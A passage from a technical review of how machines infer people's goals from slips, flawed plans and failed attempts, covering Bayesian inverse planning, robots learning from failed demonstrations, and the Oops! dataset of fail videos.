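Someone in a maze might want a gem behind two locked doors but have only one key, which works once, while two more keys lie elsewhere. He opens the first door and gets stuck at the second. A near-perfect planner who wanted that gem would have collected the other keys first. When he opens the first door, an observer who assumes near-perfect planning therefore lowers the probability that he wants the gem, even though the door leads to it.

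Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, point out that a common approach, which uses planning software to recognise plans, assumes that people can always still reach their goals. This approach cannot identify a goal that someone has made impossible to reach. Some methods reject a goal whenever the actions don't fit a plan for it. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) replaces this rule with a posterior that leaves some probability for goals that explain the actions imperfectly, so one irrelevant action need not rule out the right goal.

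Adding noise to each action helps with some failures but not others, because people go wrong in different ways:

- Execution noise is the gap between the movement a person meant to make and the one they made, as when a hand slips or someone walks a step too far.
- A planning mistake is an action the person meant to take as part of a plan that will not work. The person with one key can see both doors but doesn't think far enough ahead.
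- A false belief can make a good plan fail. He might spend the key because he thinks the second door is unlocked.

An observer can often tell an accidental action from a bad plan by what the person does next. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for the keys may have moved by accident, but someone who turns back at the bus stop has probably planned badly. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, use this example to explain why a long run of purposeful steps is unlikely to be noise. If each step had an independent 5% chance of being an accident, the probability of ten accidental steps in a row would be about one in ten trillion.

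To allow for false beliefs, an observer has to infer the goal and the belief together. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) does this with the noisy-choice model, scoring each action by how well it would serve the goal if the person's beliefs were true. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) also computes a joint posterior over goals and beliefs. Joint inference can explain more failures, but it also makes them more ambiguous. An adult who is trying to hang the loop but wrongly believes that the prong is 3 cm further to the right will keep dropping it in the same place, as would an adult who meant to drop it there.

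People sometimes depart from the expected plan on purpose. *OntoPret* (2025), a scheme for helping machines interpret human behaviour, uses the psychologist James Reason's classification of errors, which separates slips, memory lapses and mistaken plans from deliberate violations such as shortcuts. A machine that treats a shortcut as a slip may try to correct something the person meant to do.

### Following someone who plans only a few steps ahead

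Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a person as a planner with limited time to think. The planner searches for a route to the goal but stops after examining a limited number of possible situations. This limit varies at random and is seldom very small or very large. The planner then follows a partial plan towards a promising situation, and plans again when the partial plan ends or something unexpected happens.

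The search is also imperfect. The planner scores each situation by adding the length of the path to it to a rough estimate of the distance left to the goal. It usually explores situations with low totals but sometimes picks one with a higher total. If the estimate ignores locked doors, the planner can easily walk towards a gem without enough keys to reach it.

To infer the goal, the observer runs this planner for many imagined people and compares them with the real one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their procedure Sequential Inverse Plan Search:

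1. Draw a collection of hypotheses from the prior, each with its own goal.
2. Extend a hypothesis's plan only if it does not yet cover the current moment and situation.
3. Compare what each plan predicts with what the person does, and give more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it well.
4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, discard weak ones and copy strong ones.
5. Revise some hypotheses by trying another goal near the person's current position, or by replanning from where the imagined path left the real one.
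6. Add up the weights for each goal to estimate its posterior probability.

This saves work because the observer does not have to solve the whole maze for every goal in advance. It also means a goal can remain likely after the person can no longer reach it, because some of the imagined planners make the same mistake.

In one example, a person picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, and uses the key on the first of two doors that block the way to the blue gem, but never gets the blue gem. At first, the procedure cannot distinguish which of the three gems is the goal. It eliminates the red gem when the person passes its door, and infers that the blue gem is the goal when the first door to it opens.

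Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the goals in ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. The procedure's estimates correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a noisy-choice model. Part of the difference came from backtracking, which the noisy-choice model treats as fairly ordinary noise. As a result, it kept giving the wrong gem a higher probability after the person had turned back for another key.

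They also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first on a mix of efficient and inefficient computer-generated paths. The table gives the results three quarters of the way through each path. One noisy-choice version had to work out the task without help, while another used the full path in advance to choose which situations to analyse.

| Task and number of possible goals | Limited planner | Noisy choice | Noisy choice, path known in advance | Guessing |
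|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi picking up a passenger (3) | 67% | 92% | 86% | 33% |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74% | 33% | 80% | 33% |
| Spelling words with blocks (5) | 91% | 56% | 96% | 20% |
| Attacks on computer servers (20) | 87% | 5% | 100% | 5% |

The unaided noisy-choice method did no better than guessing on two of the four tasks because it could not finish its calculations. The version with advance knowledge did better than the limited planner on all four at this stage, although an observer watching live could not use it. Much of the limited planner's advantage in accuracy therefore comes from needing less computation. The limited planner did better early in the gem task, however, where it was right 74% of the time after a quarter of the path, compared with 44% for the version with advance knowledge.

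The inefficient paths also came from the same kind of planner that the procedure assumes, which makes the test easier. Paths made by five people are a better test, and on these the procedure ranked the true goal first 79% of the time with the gems and 73% with the blocks. This suggests that the procedure does not need an exact model of human planning to be useful.

### Adding slips and confused goals

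Alanqary and colleagues extended this planner so that it could also take an unintended action or temporarily pursue a garbled version of its goal. For example, someone spelling "pear" with lettered blocks might build "paer". Their model assumes a small chance of each error at each step and infers the original goal.

The analysis of the gem task used answers from eighteen participants. In one animation, a person uses a key on the first of two doors to the red gem and gets stuck. Participants settled on red as soon as the first door opened, even though they could see the person would not reach it. The extended model also settled on red at that point. The noisy-choice model shifted its estimate towards the yellow gem, the only one the person could still reach without a key. Across all 16 animations, the extended model's correlation with participants' average judgements was 0.87.

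In the block task, with 27 people and five possible words, the correlation was 0.86. People identified "pear" once they saw "paer", but the noisy-choice model rated "reap" as more likely because turning "paer" into "reap" would take fewer moves. The model measured the distance from the mistake to each possible goal and could not account for misspellings.

In the gem task, removing planning mistakes from the extended model made it do poorly on failed plans, and removing slips made it do poorly on slips. In the blocks task, simpler models matched people slightly better than the extended model did on both slips and planning mistakes. Alanqary and colleagues think this is because the planning mistakes there took only one or two moves to undo, so noise could account for them.

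People could often infer the goal without being able to say what had gone wrong. When Alanqary and colleagues asked whether there had been a mistake, people noticed 81% of the mistakes in the gem task and 70% in the block task, but they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

These correlations measure agreement with human observers, not whether those observers are right about real people. The researchers designed the animations around the kinds of mistake their model includes and adjusted its settings to fit the observers' answers. The results are good evidence that people allow for bad planning when they judge goals, but weaker evidence that they use a procedure like the model's. The model also assumes that the person and the observer know the same facts about the maze, so it leaves out false beliefs.

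### Robots that interpret people through their own experience

To compute a likelihood, a robot needs a model of what actions usually lead to. Verma and Rao (2005) proposed in *Goal-Based Imitation as Probabilistic Inference over Graphical Models* that a machine could learn this model from its environment and use it both to plan and to infer goals. They based the idea partly on how children's imitation develops.

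*A Bayesian model of imitation in infants and robots* (Rao, Shon and Meltzoff, 2007) connects goal inference to the random movements of young babies, which Meltzoff calls body babbling. By moving at random and noting what happens, a learner builds a forward model, which gives the probability of each result after each action. The learner can then assume that other people's actions work in much the same way as its own and use Bayes' rule to infer which goal would explain them.

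They tested this in a simulated maze of 400 squares with three possible destinations. The learner first explored to find out what its moves did, then watched one or two journeys to each destination. When a teacher made a new journey of 85 steps, the learner favoured the correct destination at every point on the researchers' graph except the first. But that destination also had the highest prior probability, and each point averaged several steps, which would hide brief errors.

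Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the maze does not explain why toddlers complete a person's failed act but not a machine's. They suggest that an infant who has pulled things apart before can predict that pulling outwards on both ends of the dumbbell will probably separate them. The infant then adopts this predicted result as the goal, even though the adult's hands slipped. Perhaps the infant does not apply a model learned from human bodies to the mechanical pincers.

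Under this proposal, the infant predicts an unseen result from the person's effort and works out what that result would be from the object's properties. Emulation and reading a goal would then be harder to separate than the debate between Meltzoff and Huang suggests. The proposal doesn't yet explain how an infant decides whose movements to interpret in this way, and the result of the pincer experiment depends on that decision.

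*A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Chung, Friesen and colleagues, 2015) models a case in which experience changes what an infant infers. Twelve-month-olds follow the gaze of an adult in a blindfold, but infants who have worn an opaque blindfold mostly do not. Chung and colleagues trained 60 simulated infants and gave a third of them experience of being unable to see. These infants learned that head movements made in a blindfold are not connected with any object, and they followed a blindfolded adult less, as the real infants had. The researchers gave each simulated infant only 15 training examples to imitate inexperience. With more examples, the simulated infants performed almost perfectly.

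Another version ran on a real robot arm, which moved a toy pear, lemon and chicken around a table. The robot tried each of its six actions ten times from each starting position to learn how often each one worked. It then watched a person move a toy and inferred where the person wanted the toy to go. It got the destination right for all 12 combinations of toy and movement.

The arm could use the destination to choose its own method. If a person picked up the pear and put it down elsewhere, copying that method would have succeeded only 22.5% of the time, whereas the arm's best method would have succeeded 67.5% of the time. Asking a person for help when the chance of success was below half would have raised the success rate to 82.5%. Chung and colleagues calculated these rates from the arm's practice attempts, not by counting successes in imitation.

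Every person in the table task completed the move, so a robot that only copied the results would have chosen the same destinations. The experiment shows how a robot can separate a goal from a method, but to infer the goal of a failed attempt, the robot would also need a model of how the person might fail.

### Learning how particular people go wrong

Programmers can write possible errors into a model, as Alanqary and colleagues did, or have the model learn them. *GRAIL* (2026) learns a separate policy for each candidate goal by imitating people or programs that pursued it. When someone new acts, the system finds which policy would have been most likely to produce the behaviour. It is meant for people with consistent biases, which models that treat errors as random noise often capture badly.

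If such a system had watched an adult who always pulls to the left when hanging loops, it could treat a miss on the left as evidence that the adult was trying to hang the loop. It could learn this only from demonstrations labelled with their goals, which an observer does not have when meeting a stranger. In tests on simulated grids and a reaching task with a robot arm, *GRAIL* reports substantial improvements in recognising goals.

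A robot can also infer a person's goal from when they correct its mistakes. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied people who take hold of a robot's arm when it seems to be going wrong. They trained a model to predict when a person would step in for each possible goal, then used Bayes' rule to estimate the goal from the time of the correction. Timing helped the robot infer the goal from the start of the correction, but did little to refine the estimate once the person had let go.

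### Using language models to suggest goals

Baker, Zhi-Xuan, Alanqary and their colleagues all gave their models a short list of possible goals. A toddler with a loop has no such list. If the right goal is missing from the list, applying Bayes' rule can only assign probabilities to wrong ones. Several recent systems use a large language model to propose candidate goals.

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model generates hypotheses about what a person wants and gives each a prior probability. It then lists the actions the person might take next and estimates how likely each is under every hypothesis. After observing the real action, the system updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, either by calculation or by prompting the language model again. In *AutoToM* (2025), a language model generates a small set of hypotheses,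 and the system removes unlikely ones and compares the rest using the model's probability estimates.

A language model gives the observer knowledge that would be hard to program, such as that people often hang loops on prongs. But the same model may both overlook a goal and misjudge the ones it suggests, and calculating the probabilities correctly won't fix either error. The likelihoods also still have to allow for slips and bad plans. If the model assigns a very low probability to someone missing the prong when they want to hang the loop on it, the observer will treat a miss as strong evidence against that goal, just as it would if it assumed the demonstrator was a near-perfect planner.

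Language models can also rank a given list of candidate goals directly. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tests this with block-stacking puzzles. In one example, a model saw blocks being put into place and correctly identified the goal as a stack with C on A and A on S. In another, it rated all the candidates equally because a single action did not distinguish between them, which is sensible when the evidence is weak. However, the blocks go where they should in these examples, so they don't show whether the model can infer a goal from a failed attempt.

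Inferring a goal is easier when people explain what they are doing. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) analyses people thinking aloud as they play unfamiliar games, and language models playing the same games. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, classified the purpose of each stretch of play, such as pursuing a goal or testing how something worked. An author checked 30 classifications and found all of them correct, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere above about 90%. However, GPT-5.6 Sol could use what players said or wrote about their reasoning, while someone watching a silent adult with a loop has no such explanation. The categories were also broader than specific goals.

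*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a method that keeps a changing set of possible goals in ordinary language and can ask the person a question if the answer seems worth the interruption. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) suggests using language models to propose goals from a broad instruction, while the robot acts in ways that prompt the person to reveal which one they mean.

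Accuracy is harder to measure without a fixed list of goals, because observers can describe a goal in many ways and several answers may be reasonable. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025) has another language model compare each answer with a reference goal and score it 1 if very relevant, 0.5 if borderline and 0 if irrelevant. For failed acts, this scoring would have to be strict about small differences in wording, since "put the loop on the prong" and "put the loop by the prong" call for different actions.

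Models that work from images can miss the attempt altogether. *MindPower* (2025) describes a scene in which a man in a wheelchair tries to reach a distant cup. GPT-4o described him as opening a refrigerator, and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, inferred that he was hungry. A model trained for the benchmark identified that he could not reach the cup. This is one example, and the two general models are now old, but the surroundings seem to have influenced both of their answers more than the man's reaching did.

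In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed the surroundings by testing nine newer models on animations of moving triangles. The models attributed too little intention to triangles whose movements suggest that one is responding to the other's thoughts. On these animations, the models' average score was more than three times closer to the average for a group of autistic adults than to the average for non-autistic adults. For triangles with simpler goal-directed movements, the models scored close to non-autistic adults. The models may therefore be able to recognise that someone is reaching for something, but the animations did not test whether they could work out the goal of a failed reach.

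## A robot that treats human failures as examples to avoid

The robot in Grollman and Billard's *Donut as I do* searches near its teacher's failed attempts for a movement that works, while trying not to repeat them. It never works out what the teacher was trying to do. The title puns on "do not", and *When robots learn from our mistakes* (2011), an announcement by EPFL, the Swiss university where Grollman and Billard worked, compares the hole in the donut to the wrong movement and the dough around it to the alternatives worth exploring. They extended the method in a 2012 journal article.

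### A foam block and a catapult

In one task, the robot had to make a foam block stand on end by pushing up on the side that stuck out over the edge of a table. The arm could not stay in contact with the block all the way up, so it had to flick the block. The block fell back if the arm pushed too gently and toppled over the other side if it pushed too hard. In the other task, the arm pushed a catapult to launch a small ball into a basket on the opposite wall.

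Members of the laboratory demonstrated by guiding the robot's arm through the movement by hand. Grollman and Billard gave the robot two failed attempts to learn from and no successful ones. They repeated this with ten sets of failures for the block and three for the basket. Only one joint moved in each task, so the robot had to learn how fast to move that joint at each angle.

### How the donut works

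The robot records the joint's angle and speed throughout the failed attempts, then proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of overlapping bell curves, to the recorded pairs of angle and speed.
2. For the joint's current angle, use the mixture to predict how fast the demonstrators would have moved it.
3. Replace each predicted bell curve with a donut distribution, which can dip in the middle and rise on either side.
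4. Move at a speed where the resulting distribution peaks. To keep the movement smooth, start looking for the peak from the speed chosen a moment ago.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the arm stops or time runs out.
6. If the attempt failed, add it to the data, update the mixture and try again.

In one dimension, the donut is twice a wide bell curve minus a narrower one with the same centre:

D(v) = 2 × N(v; μ, a) − N(v; μ, b), where a > b

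Here v is the speed, and N(v; μ, a) is the height at v of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation a. The total area is 2 − 1 = 1, as a probability distribution requires. If the demonstrated speeds have a standard deviation of σ, the widest donut has a = 3.12σ and b = 1.56σ. The two curves then cancel at the mean, and the peaks lie 3σ on either side of it.

The robot doesn't always use the widest donut. An exploration parameter, ε, depends on V, the variance of the demonstrated speeds:

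ε = 1 − 1 / (1 + V)

When ε is 0, the donut has a single peak at the mean, much like an ordinary bell curve. As ε approaches 1, the hole deepens and the peaks move apart.

Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, assume that the person is attempting the task and tries to correct each failure. If so, the parts of the movement that stay the same across attempts are probably right, while the parts that vary are probably wrong, and the variation suggests which values to try.

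Suppose two demonstrators' speeds at a particular joint angle average 10 units, and a single bell curve describes both. The table shows the formulas' results for different amounts of disagreement between the demonstrators.

| Demonstrated speeds | V | ε | Speeds the robot favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 10.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 9.96 or 10.04 |
| 9 and 11 | 1 | 0.5 | 9.03 or 10.97 |
| 8 and 12 | 4 | 0.8 | 6.3 or 13.7 |

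The robot roughly copies the demonstrators' average when they nearly agree, and tries speeds outside their range when they disagree widely. The middle row is awkward because the robot favours almost exactly the two speeds at which people failed. This happens because the hole lies at the average of the failures, not at each one. The robot is still unlikely to repeat a whole failed attempt, since it chooses a new speed at every angle.

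### Four to eight tries

The robot stood the block up after an average of 4.2 tries and got the ball into the basket after 6.7. In these runs, it had no information about how close each try had come.

Grollman and Billard also ran a version with a reward. For the block, the reward depended on how close it came to standing upright or, if it fell over the other side, how fast it was moving as it passed upright. For the ball, the reward depended on how far above or below the lip of the basket the ball hit the wall. The robot gave attempts with higher rewards more weight when it updated its mixture. The comparison method, PoWER, averages the settings of earlier attempts, weighted by their rewards, and adds random variation. Researchers usually start it from a successful demonstration, but here it started from the same failures.

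| Average tries to success (± standard deviation) | Block | Basket |
|---|---|---|
| Donut without reward | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Donut with reward | 4.3 ± 0.5 | 7.7 ± 0.6 |
| PoWER with reward | 4.6 ± 2.2 | 11.0 ± 5.3 |
| People | 5.2 ± 3.1 | 3.5 ± 1.7 |

The averages don't establish that the donut is faster than PoWER, especially for the basket, which had only three sets of demonstrations. But the donut was more consistent. Grollman and Billard think this is because it concentrates on the parts of the movement where the demonstrations differ, while PoWER varies every part equally.

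The reward did not make the donut method faster. The robot also seems to have needed fewer tries than people on the block task, but its count leaves out the two human failures it learned from. If those count as tries, people needed fewer tries on both tasks.

Grollman and Billard did not compare their robot with one that started from random movements on either task. They argue that random exploration would be unlikely to succeed because both tasks need accurate speeds at particular moments. That is plausible, but without the comparison it is hard to say how much the failed demonstrations helped.

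### A person decides when the robot has succeeded

Neither the mixture nor the donut represents a standing block or a ball in a basket. Grollman and Billard explain in their workshop paper that a human observer stopped the robot when it succeeded. In the runs with a reward, cameras measured the result, but the researchers wrote the formula that scored it. In a correction to *How Robots Can Learn From Your Pathetic Failures*, a report for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Ackerman (2011) said that the robot could not yet infer the person's overall goal.

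The observer supplies the robot's goal, and the demonstrations only determine where the robot searches. If the observer left the room, the robot could throw the ball into the basket, record the throw as another failure and change its next throw. If the observer wanted the ball to hit the wall below the basket, the robot could search in the same way from the same two demonstrations and stop at a different result.

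The robot therefore achieves something it has never seen, but not in the way toddlers seem to. Unlike the toddlers in Meltzoff's experiment, which partly inspired this work, the robot needs to be told when it has succeeded.

Hertel and Ahmadzadeh (2021), in *Learning from Successful and Failed Demonstrations via Optimization*, likewise relied on a person to recognise success. In one experiment, a robot started from a single failed movement that ran into an obstacle the robot could not detect. A person labelled each new attempt as a failure or a success, and the robot found a clear route after three rounds. The researchers had specified where the movement should start and end, so the robot only had to learn from its failures which routes to avoid.

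### A hole for every failure

The original donut has problems when a task involves more than one joint. The arm soon reaches positions that no demonstrator visited, where the mixture predicts human movements poorly. When two donuts lie close together, the raised part of one can also fill in the hole of the other, which makes the robot more likely to repeat a known failure.

For harder tasks, Grollman and Billard replaced the mixture of donuts with a "multidonut", which covers the settings for a whole attempt, such as how hard and at what angle to hit a ball. In one dimension, the probability of trying a setting x is

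P(x) ∝ N(x; μ, σ) × ∏ₖ [1 − exp(−(x − xₖ)² / 2sₖ²)]

The bell curve keeps the search near the human attempts. The symbol ∏ means that the robot multiplies the brackets for all the failures. Each bracket is 0 at its failed setting xₖ, about 0.39 at a distance of one hole width sₖ, and about 0.86 at two hole widths. The robot then draws a setting at random from this distribution. Unlike the original donut, the multidonut has a hole at each failure, and the other brackets cannot fill it in.

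Grollman and Billard tested it with a simulated mini-golf game and with an abstract task in which only one point counted as success. Six people chose settings until they succeeded, and the robot learned from their failures. The table gives the average number of tries the robot needed in one of the hardest cases. The "no holes" version used only the bell curve, and the last version centred that curve on the person's final failed attempt.

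| Person | Failures used | No holes | Holes of fixed width | Near the last failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 7 | 3,356 | 6,547 | 335 |
| G | 8 | 13,000 | 274,418 | 64,756 |
| D | 9 | 147 | 80 | 45 |
| M | 18 | 1,061 | 759 | 420 |
| J | 29 | 60 | 59 | 198 |
| K | 33 | 446 | 135 | 51 |

Avoiding the failures helped for three of these people, made almost no difference for J, and made the search much longer for S and G. For everyone except J, searching near the last failure took fewer tries than using holes, and it was the best overall across the experiments. In tasks with many possible solutions, all the methods did about equally well.

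These results favour using a failure as a guide to where success might be, rather than only as something to avoid. Grollman and Billard conclude that people get closer with practice because they receive much richer feedback than the robot. In the abstract task, for instance, colours gave people feedback on the settings they tried, while the robot learned only that its tries had failed.

### Learning ping-pong from poor players

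*Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems* (Rai, de Chambrier and Billard, 2013) tested the multidonut on a game similar to ping-pong. A humanoid robot launched a ball by hitting a catapult with one arm, then tried to hit the ball with a racket in the other. Thirteen people controlled the robot for about 20 rounds each and hit the ball in 53 of 266 rounds. The racket could reach the ball in only one position, so the robot mainly had to learn the launch speed and how long to wait before swinging.

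Rai and colleagues started the robot's search from either five human attempts or five random settings, a comparison missing from the block and basket experiments. Both worked about equally well when the robot had to learn only the delay, but the human attempts led to faster learning when it had to learn the speed as well. The results suggest that human attempts become more useful as the number of possibilities grows, because a few random guesses are then less likely to land near a solution.

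However, the human attempts could include successes. If the researchers had drawn sets of five at random from all 266 rounds, about two thirds of the sets would have contained at least one success. The robot's advantage may therefore have come partly from people's successes.

The test of success also depended on earlier successes. Rai and colleagues fitted a bell curve to successful human rounds. For most of the robot's training, they counted a new setting as a success if it fell close enough to the centre of this curve, without having the robot hit a real ball. They also used the distance from the centre to set the size of each hole, so the robot had some information about how wrong each failure was.

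They used this test to compare the robot with the people who had succeeded at least ten times. These people needed fewer rounds to reach ten successes, but the robot was more consistent after its first success.

Errors built up in the real machine's motors and slowed the launch, so a setting that had worked stopped working after about four rounds. The multidonut then made a small hole at that setting and moved on to others nearby. The robot hit the ball in five to eight of ten rounds. Rai and colleagues tried this only with the delay, and the robot did about equally well whether its training had started from human or random settings.

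### Good throws that failed on a robot

A demonstration can also fail because the robot's body differs from the person's. In *Robot learning by observing humans activities and modeling failures*, Michieletto, Rizzi and Menegatti (2013) used recordings of 12 people throwing a ball overhead, none of whom knew they were teaching a robot. The people all threw correctly, but the small humanoid robot NAO has such short forearms that the researchers had to transfer the human elbow's movement to the robot's shoulder. After this change, only 11 of the 34 usable throws landed in a basket 40 cm away.

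Michieletto and colleagues used an adapted version of the original donut method to generate 15 new throws from each of three sets of demonstrations. The robot scored on 11 of the 15 throws generated from the 23 failures alone, 13 of those from the 11 successes alone, and only four of those from all 34 demonstrations. A standard method that follows the average of the demonstrations missed with every set. Even the average of the successful throws hit the rim and bounced out, which helps explain how a method that avoids the average could do well when given only successes.

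The robot kept throwing after it scored, and it added every new throw to the mixture, including the successful ones. When it started from all 34 throws, it scored on its fifth and sixth attempts and then missed six times in a row. It had no way to detect that it should repeat a successful throw. The 15 throws in each sequence also depended on one another, so the totals only roughly indicate how well each set of demonstrations works.

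The people in the recordings had succeeded in their own throws, so they were not correcting failures. The donut can therefore find a solution even when one of Grollman and Billard's assumptions is false, if a solution lies close enough to the demonstrations.

### When the search goes the wrong way

Hertel and Ahmadzadeh object that failed demonstrations are not always close attempts. But even close attempts can mislead the robot if they lie evenly around the goal. In the earlier example, an adult dropped a loop 3 cm to the left of a prong, 3 cm to the right and directly below it, and an observer using Bayes' rule inferred the right goal. If a robot applied a single donut to the same sideways distances, the donut's hole would be over the prong, so the robot would favour letting go about 5 cm to the left or right, further away than any of the adult's misses. Each new failure would widen the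 spread and push the next try further out.

That calculation measures distance in centimetres. In metres, the variance of the same drops is 0.0006, so ε is almost zero and the robot would let go within a millimetre of the prong's centre line. How much the robot explores therefore depends on the units, and someone has to choose a suitable scale for each task.

A mistake that all the demonstrators share causes a different problem, because the robot explores least where they agree. People are likely to share a mistake when they learned the skill from the same teacher or misunderstand a machine in the same way. Suppose two people slow the arm just before the catapult releases the ball because they are afraid of hitting the table. They move at 9.8 and 10.2 units, but the ball needs a speed of 13 to reach the basket. Because they nearly agree, the robot tries 9.96 or 10.04. The ball falls short,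 the robot adds this attempt to its data, and the agreement appears even stronger. Earlier in the movement, the two people moved at 8 and 12 units, so the robot explores widely there, even though this difference has no effect on the throw. An observer who only rejects each throw doesn't tell the robot which part to change.

People can also disagree because there are several good ways to do something. In another of Hertel and Ahmadzadeh's experiments, two successful movements passed an obstacle on different sides, and a robot that learned only from these took a route between them and hit the obstacle. The disagreement didn't mean that either person had made a mistake, but avoiding the average of their movements would still have helped the robot.

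Later methods often combine failures with successes, because successes give the robot more information about where to go. Hertel and Ahmadzadeh's robot stays close to the average successful movement and away from the average failed one. In *Failing Forward* (2026), Zheng, Marri and colleagues train one component on successful robot movements and another on failed ones, then steer the robot away from what the second component would do. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) warns that adding failures without careful selection can make training unstable.

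How close a failure comes to success still matters in this newer work. *Learning from Failure* (2026) describes a system that corrects a robot's failed movements by comparing them with successful ones. In an analysis of 37 failures, the usable corrections came mainly from movements that had strayed by less than about 3 cm on average. When a movement had strayed further, the system found fewer successful examples similar enough to correct it.

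## Learning to recognise goals from videos of failures

Grollman and Billard's robot learned from a few failed attempts at one task, and a person told it when it had succeeded. Some computer-vision researchers have instead collected thousands of failures at many different tasks, hoping that a network trained on them would learn to distinguish what people do from what they are trying to do.

In *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2020) introduced the video dataset that much of this work uses. They argue that other video datasets are biased towards success because people are usually competent.

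### Twenty thousand fail videos

The Oops! dataset contains 20,338 clips, totalling more than 50 hours, from YouTube compilations of "fail" videos. In one clip, someone tries to jump off a raft and trips into the sea. Half of the clips last less than eight seconds.

Paid workers watched all the test clips and some of the training clips, and marked the moment in each when the action stopped being intentional. Three people marked each clip, and their marks typically differed by about half a second. Toddlers make a similar distinction when they copy an adult's intended action and leave out the accident. But the marks only show when the failure happened, not what the person in the clip wanted to do.

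The failures in Oops! have many causes, including slips, bad planning, icy ground and a bird swooping in. Someone who slides on ice may only have been walking along, so these accidents are not always failed attempts like those in Meltzoff's experiment.

Epstein and colleagues tested how well networks could find the moment workers had marked, and had a fourth person mark the test clips for comparison. Their best network had first learned to name actions from Kinetics, a dataset of more than 600,000 labelled videos. It came within a second of a worker's mark on 75.9% of clips, compared with 88.0% for the fourth person. Within a quarter of a second, the figures were 46.7% and 62.1%. The one-second test is fairly easy because the clips are short, and always choosing the middle scores 53.1%.

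Another network learned without action labels, by predicting whether a video had been sped up or slowed down. Epstein and colleagues chose this task because speed affects how deliberate an action looks. Sitting down slowly looks intentional, for example, but dropping suddenly into a chair looks like a fall. The network located the start of the failure to within a second in 65.3% of cases. A simpler system that measured only the amount of movement scored 50.7%, so sudden movement alone doesn't reliably reveal when an action fails.

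### Training on where the failure falls

Epstein and Vondrick (2021), in *Learning Goals from Failure*, tried to infer the goal behind a failed action from when the failure occurred. They cite Meltzoff's work as a reason to think failures would help in learning goals. Their opening example of how an action differs from its goal is a person heating a wine bottle with a blowtorch to open it.

Their network turns each one-second clip into 512 numbers that describe the movement in it. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then adjusts each clip's numbers using the other clips. The adjusted numbers form a path through a 512-dimensional space, with one point for each second of video.

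The network learns from two prediction tasks, neither of which uses labels for what people were trying to do. For each clip, it predicts whether the marked failure comes before, during or after that clip. It also predicts whether the whole sequence is intact, since Epstein and Vondrick altered about a quarter of the training sequences by swapping two parts or splicing in footage from another video. The second task counts half as much as the first in training.

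The table compares this network with the one trained on Kinetics and with a network that used the same failure labels but had no transformer. The first column shows how often each network correctly classified a clip as intentional, transitional or unintentional.

| | Type of clip | Failure within 1 s | Failure within 0.25 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| With transformer | 77.9% | 72.4% | 39.9% |
| Kinetics, then failure labels | 64.0% | 75.9% | 46.7% |
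| Failure labels, no transformer | 59.4% | 68.7% | 39.8% |
| Chance | 33.3% | 25.9% | 6.8% |

The 14-point advantage in classification is little evidence that the network recognises goals. A clip's type depends only on where it falls relative to the failure, so a network that can use the rest of the video has a large advantage with ambiguous clips. The network without a transformer was trained on the same failure labels but did worst, which suggests that the improvement came from relating different moments to one another. The transformer network was also slightly worse than the Kinetics network at finding the failure.

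### Reading goals from the frozen network

To find out whether the network had learned anything about goals, Epstein and Vondrick asked paid workers "What was the goal in this video?" and "What went wrong?" for several thousand of the videos. They reduced the answers to a subject, a verb and an object. They then trained a single linear layer to predict these words from the network's output, without changing the network itself. A linear layer is too simple to work out much by itself, so if it can predict goals, the network's output probably contains information about them.

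The next table shows how often the first guess was right, including for random features, which should contain little useful information about the video.

| Features | Subject | Verb | Object | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With transformer | 34.3% | 29.7% | 45.0% | 3.3% |
| Failure labels, no transformer | 29.4% | 26.4% | 44.7% | 2.9% |
| Kinetics | 26.8% | 27.3% | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| Random | 23.7% | 22.7% | 44.8% | 1.4% |

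The network predicted all three words correctly about once in 30 attempts. Its 45.0% accuracy on objects is no evidence of understanding, because random features reached 44.8%. The linear layer had presumably learned to predict common words. The improvement over random features was larger for subjects, but knowing whether the subject is a man or a dog doesn't reveal the goal. Verbs reveal more about the goal, and the network beat random features on them by seven percentage points.

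These scores also mix two tasks. Before the failure begins, the correct answer is the person's goal. Afterwards, it is what went wrong, such as "man spills groceries", which was not the man's goal. So the network gets credit for naming a goal only from the part of the video before anything goes wrong, whereas an observer in Meltzoff's experiment has to infer the goal from the failure itself.

The workers' answers are also guesses, because nobody asked the people in the YouTube videos what they were trying to do.

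Epstein and Vondrick conclude that learning from failures is crucial for representing goals. Their comparison with the Kinetics network only weakly supports this, because the two networks differ in design as well as in whether they learned from failures. Random features even beat the Kinetics network on objects. With five guesses allowed, the Kinetics network got all three words right more often than theirs did (16.5% against 14.4%). A fairer test would be to train the same transformer network on similar videos of people succeeding.

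### Changing a failure until it looks intentional

Epstein and Vondrick also tried to recover the goal from the failed part of a video, with a procedure they call action auto-correct. It works on the network's description of the video, not on the images:

1. Find the clips that the network classes as unintentional.
2. Adjust the numbers describing those clips slightly, in the direction that makes the network more likely to class them as intentional.
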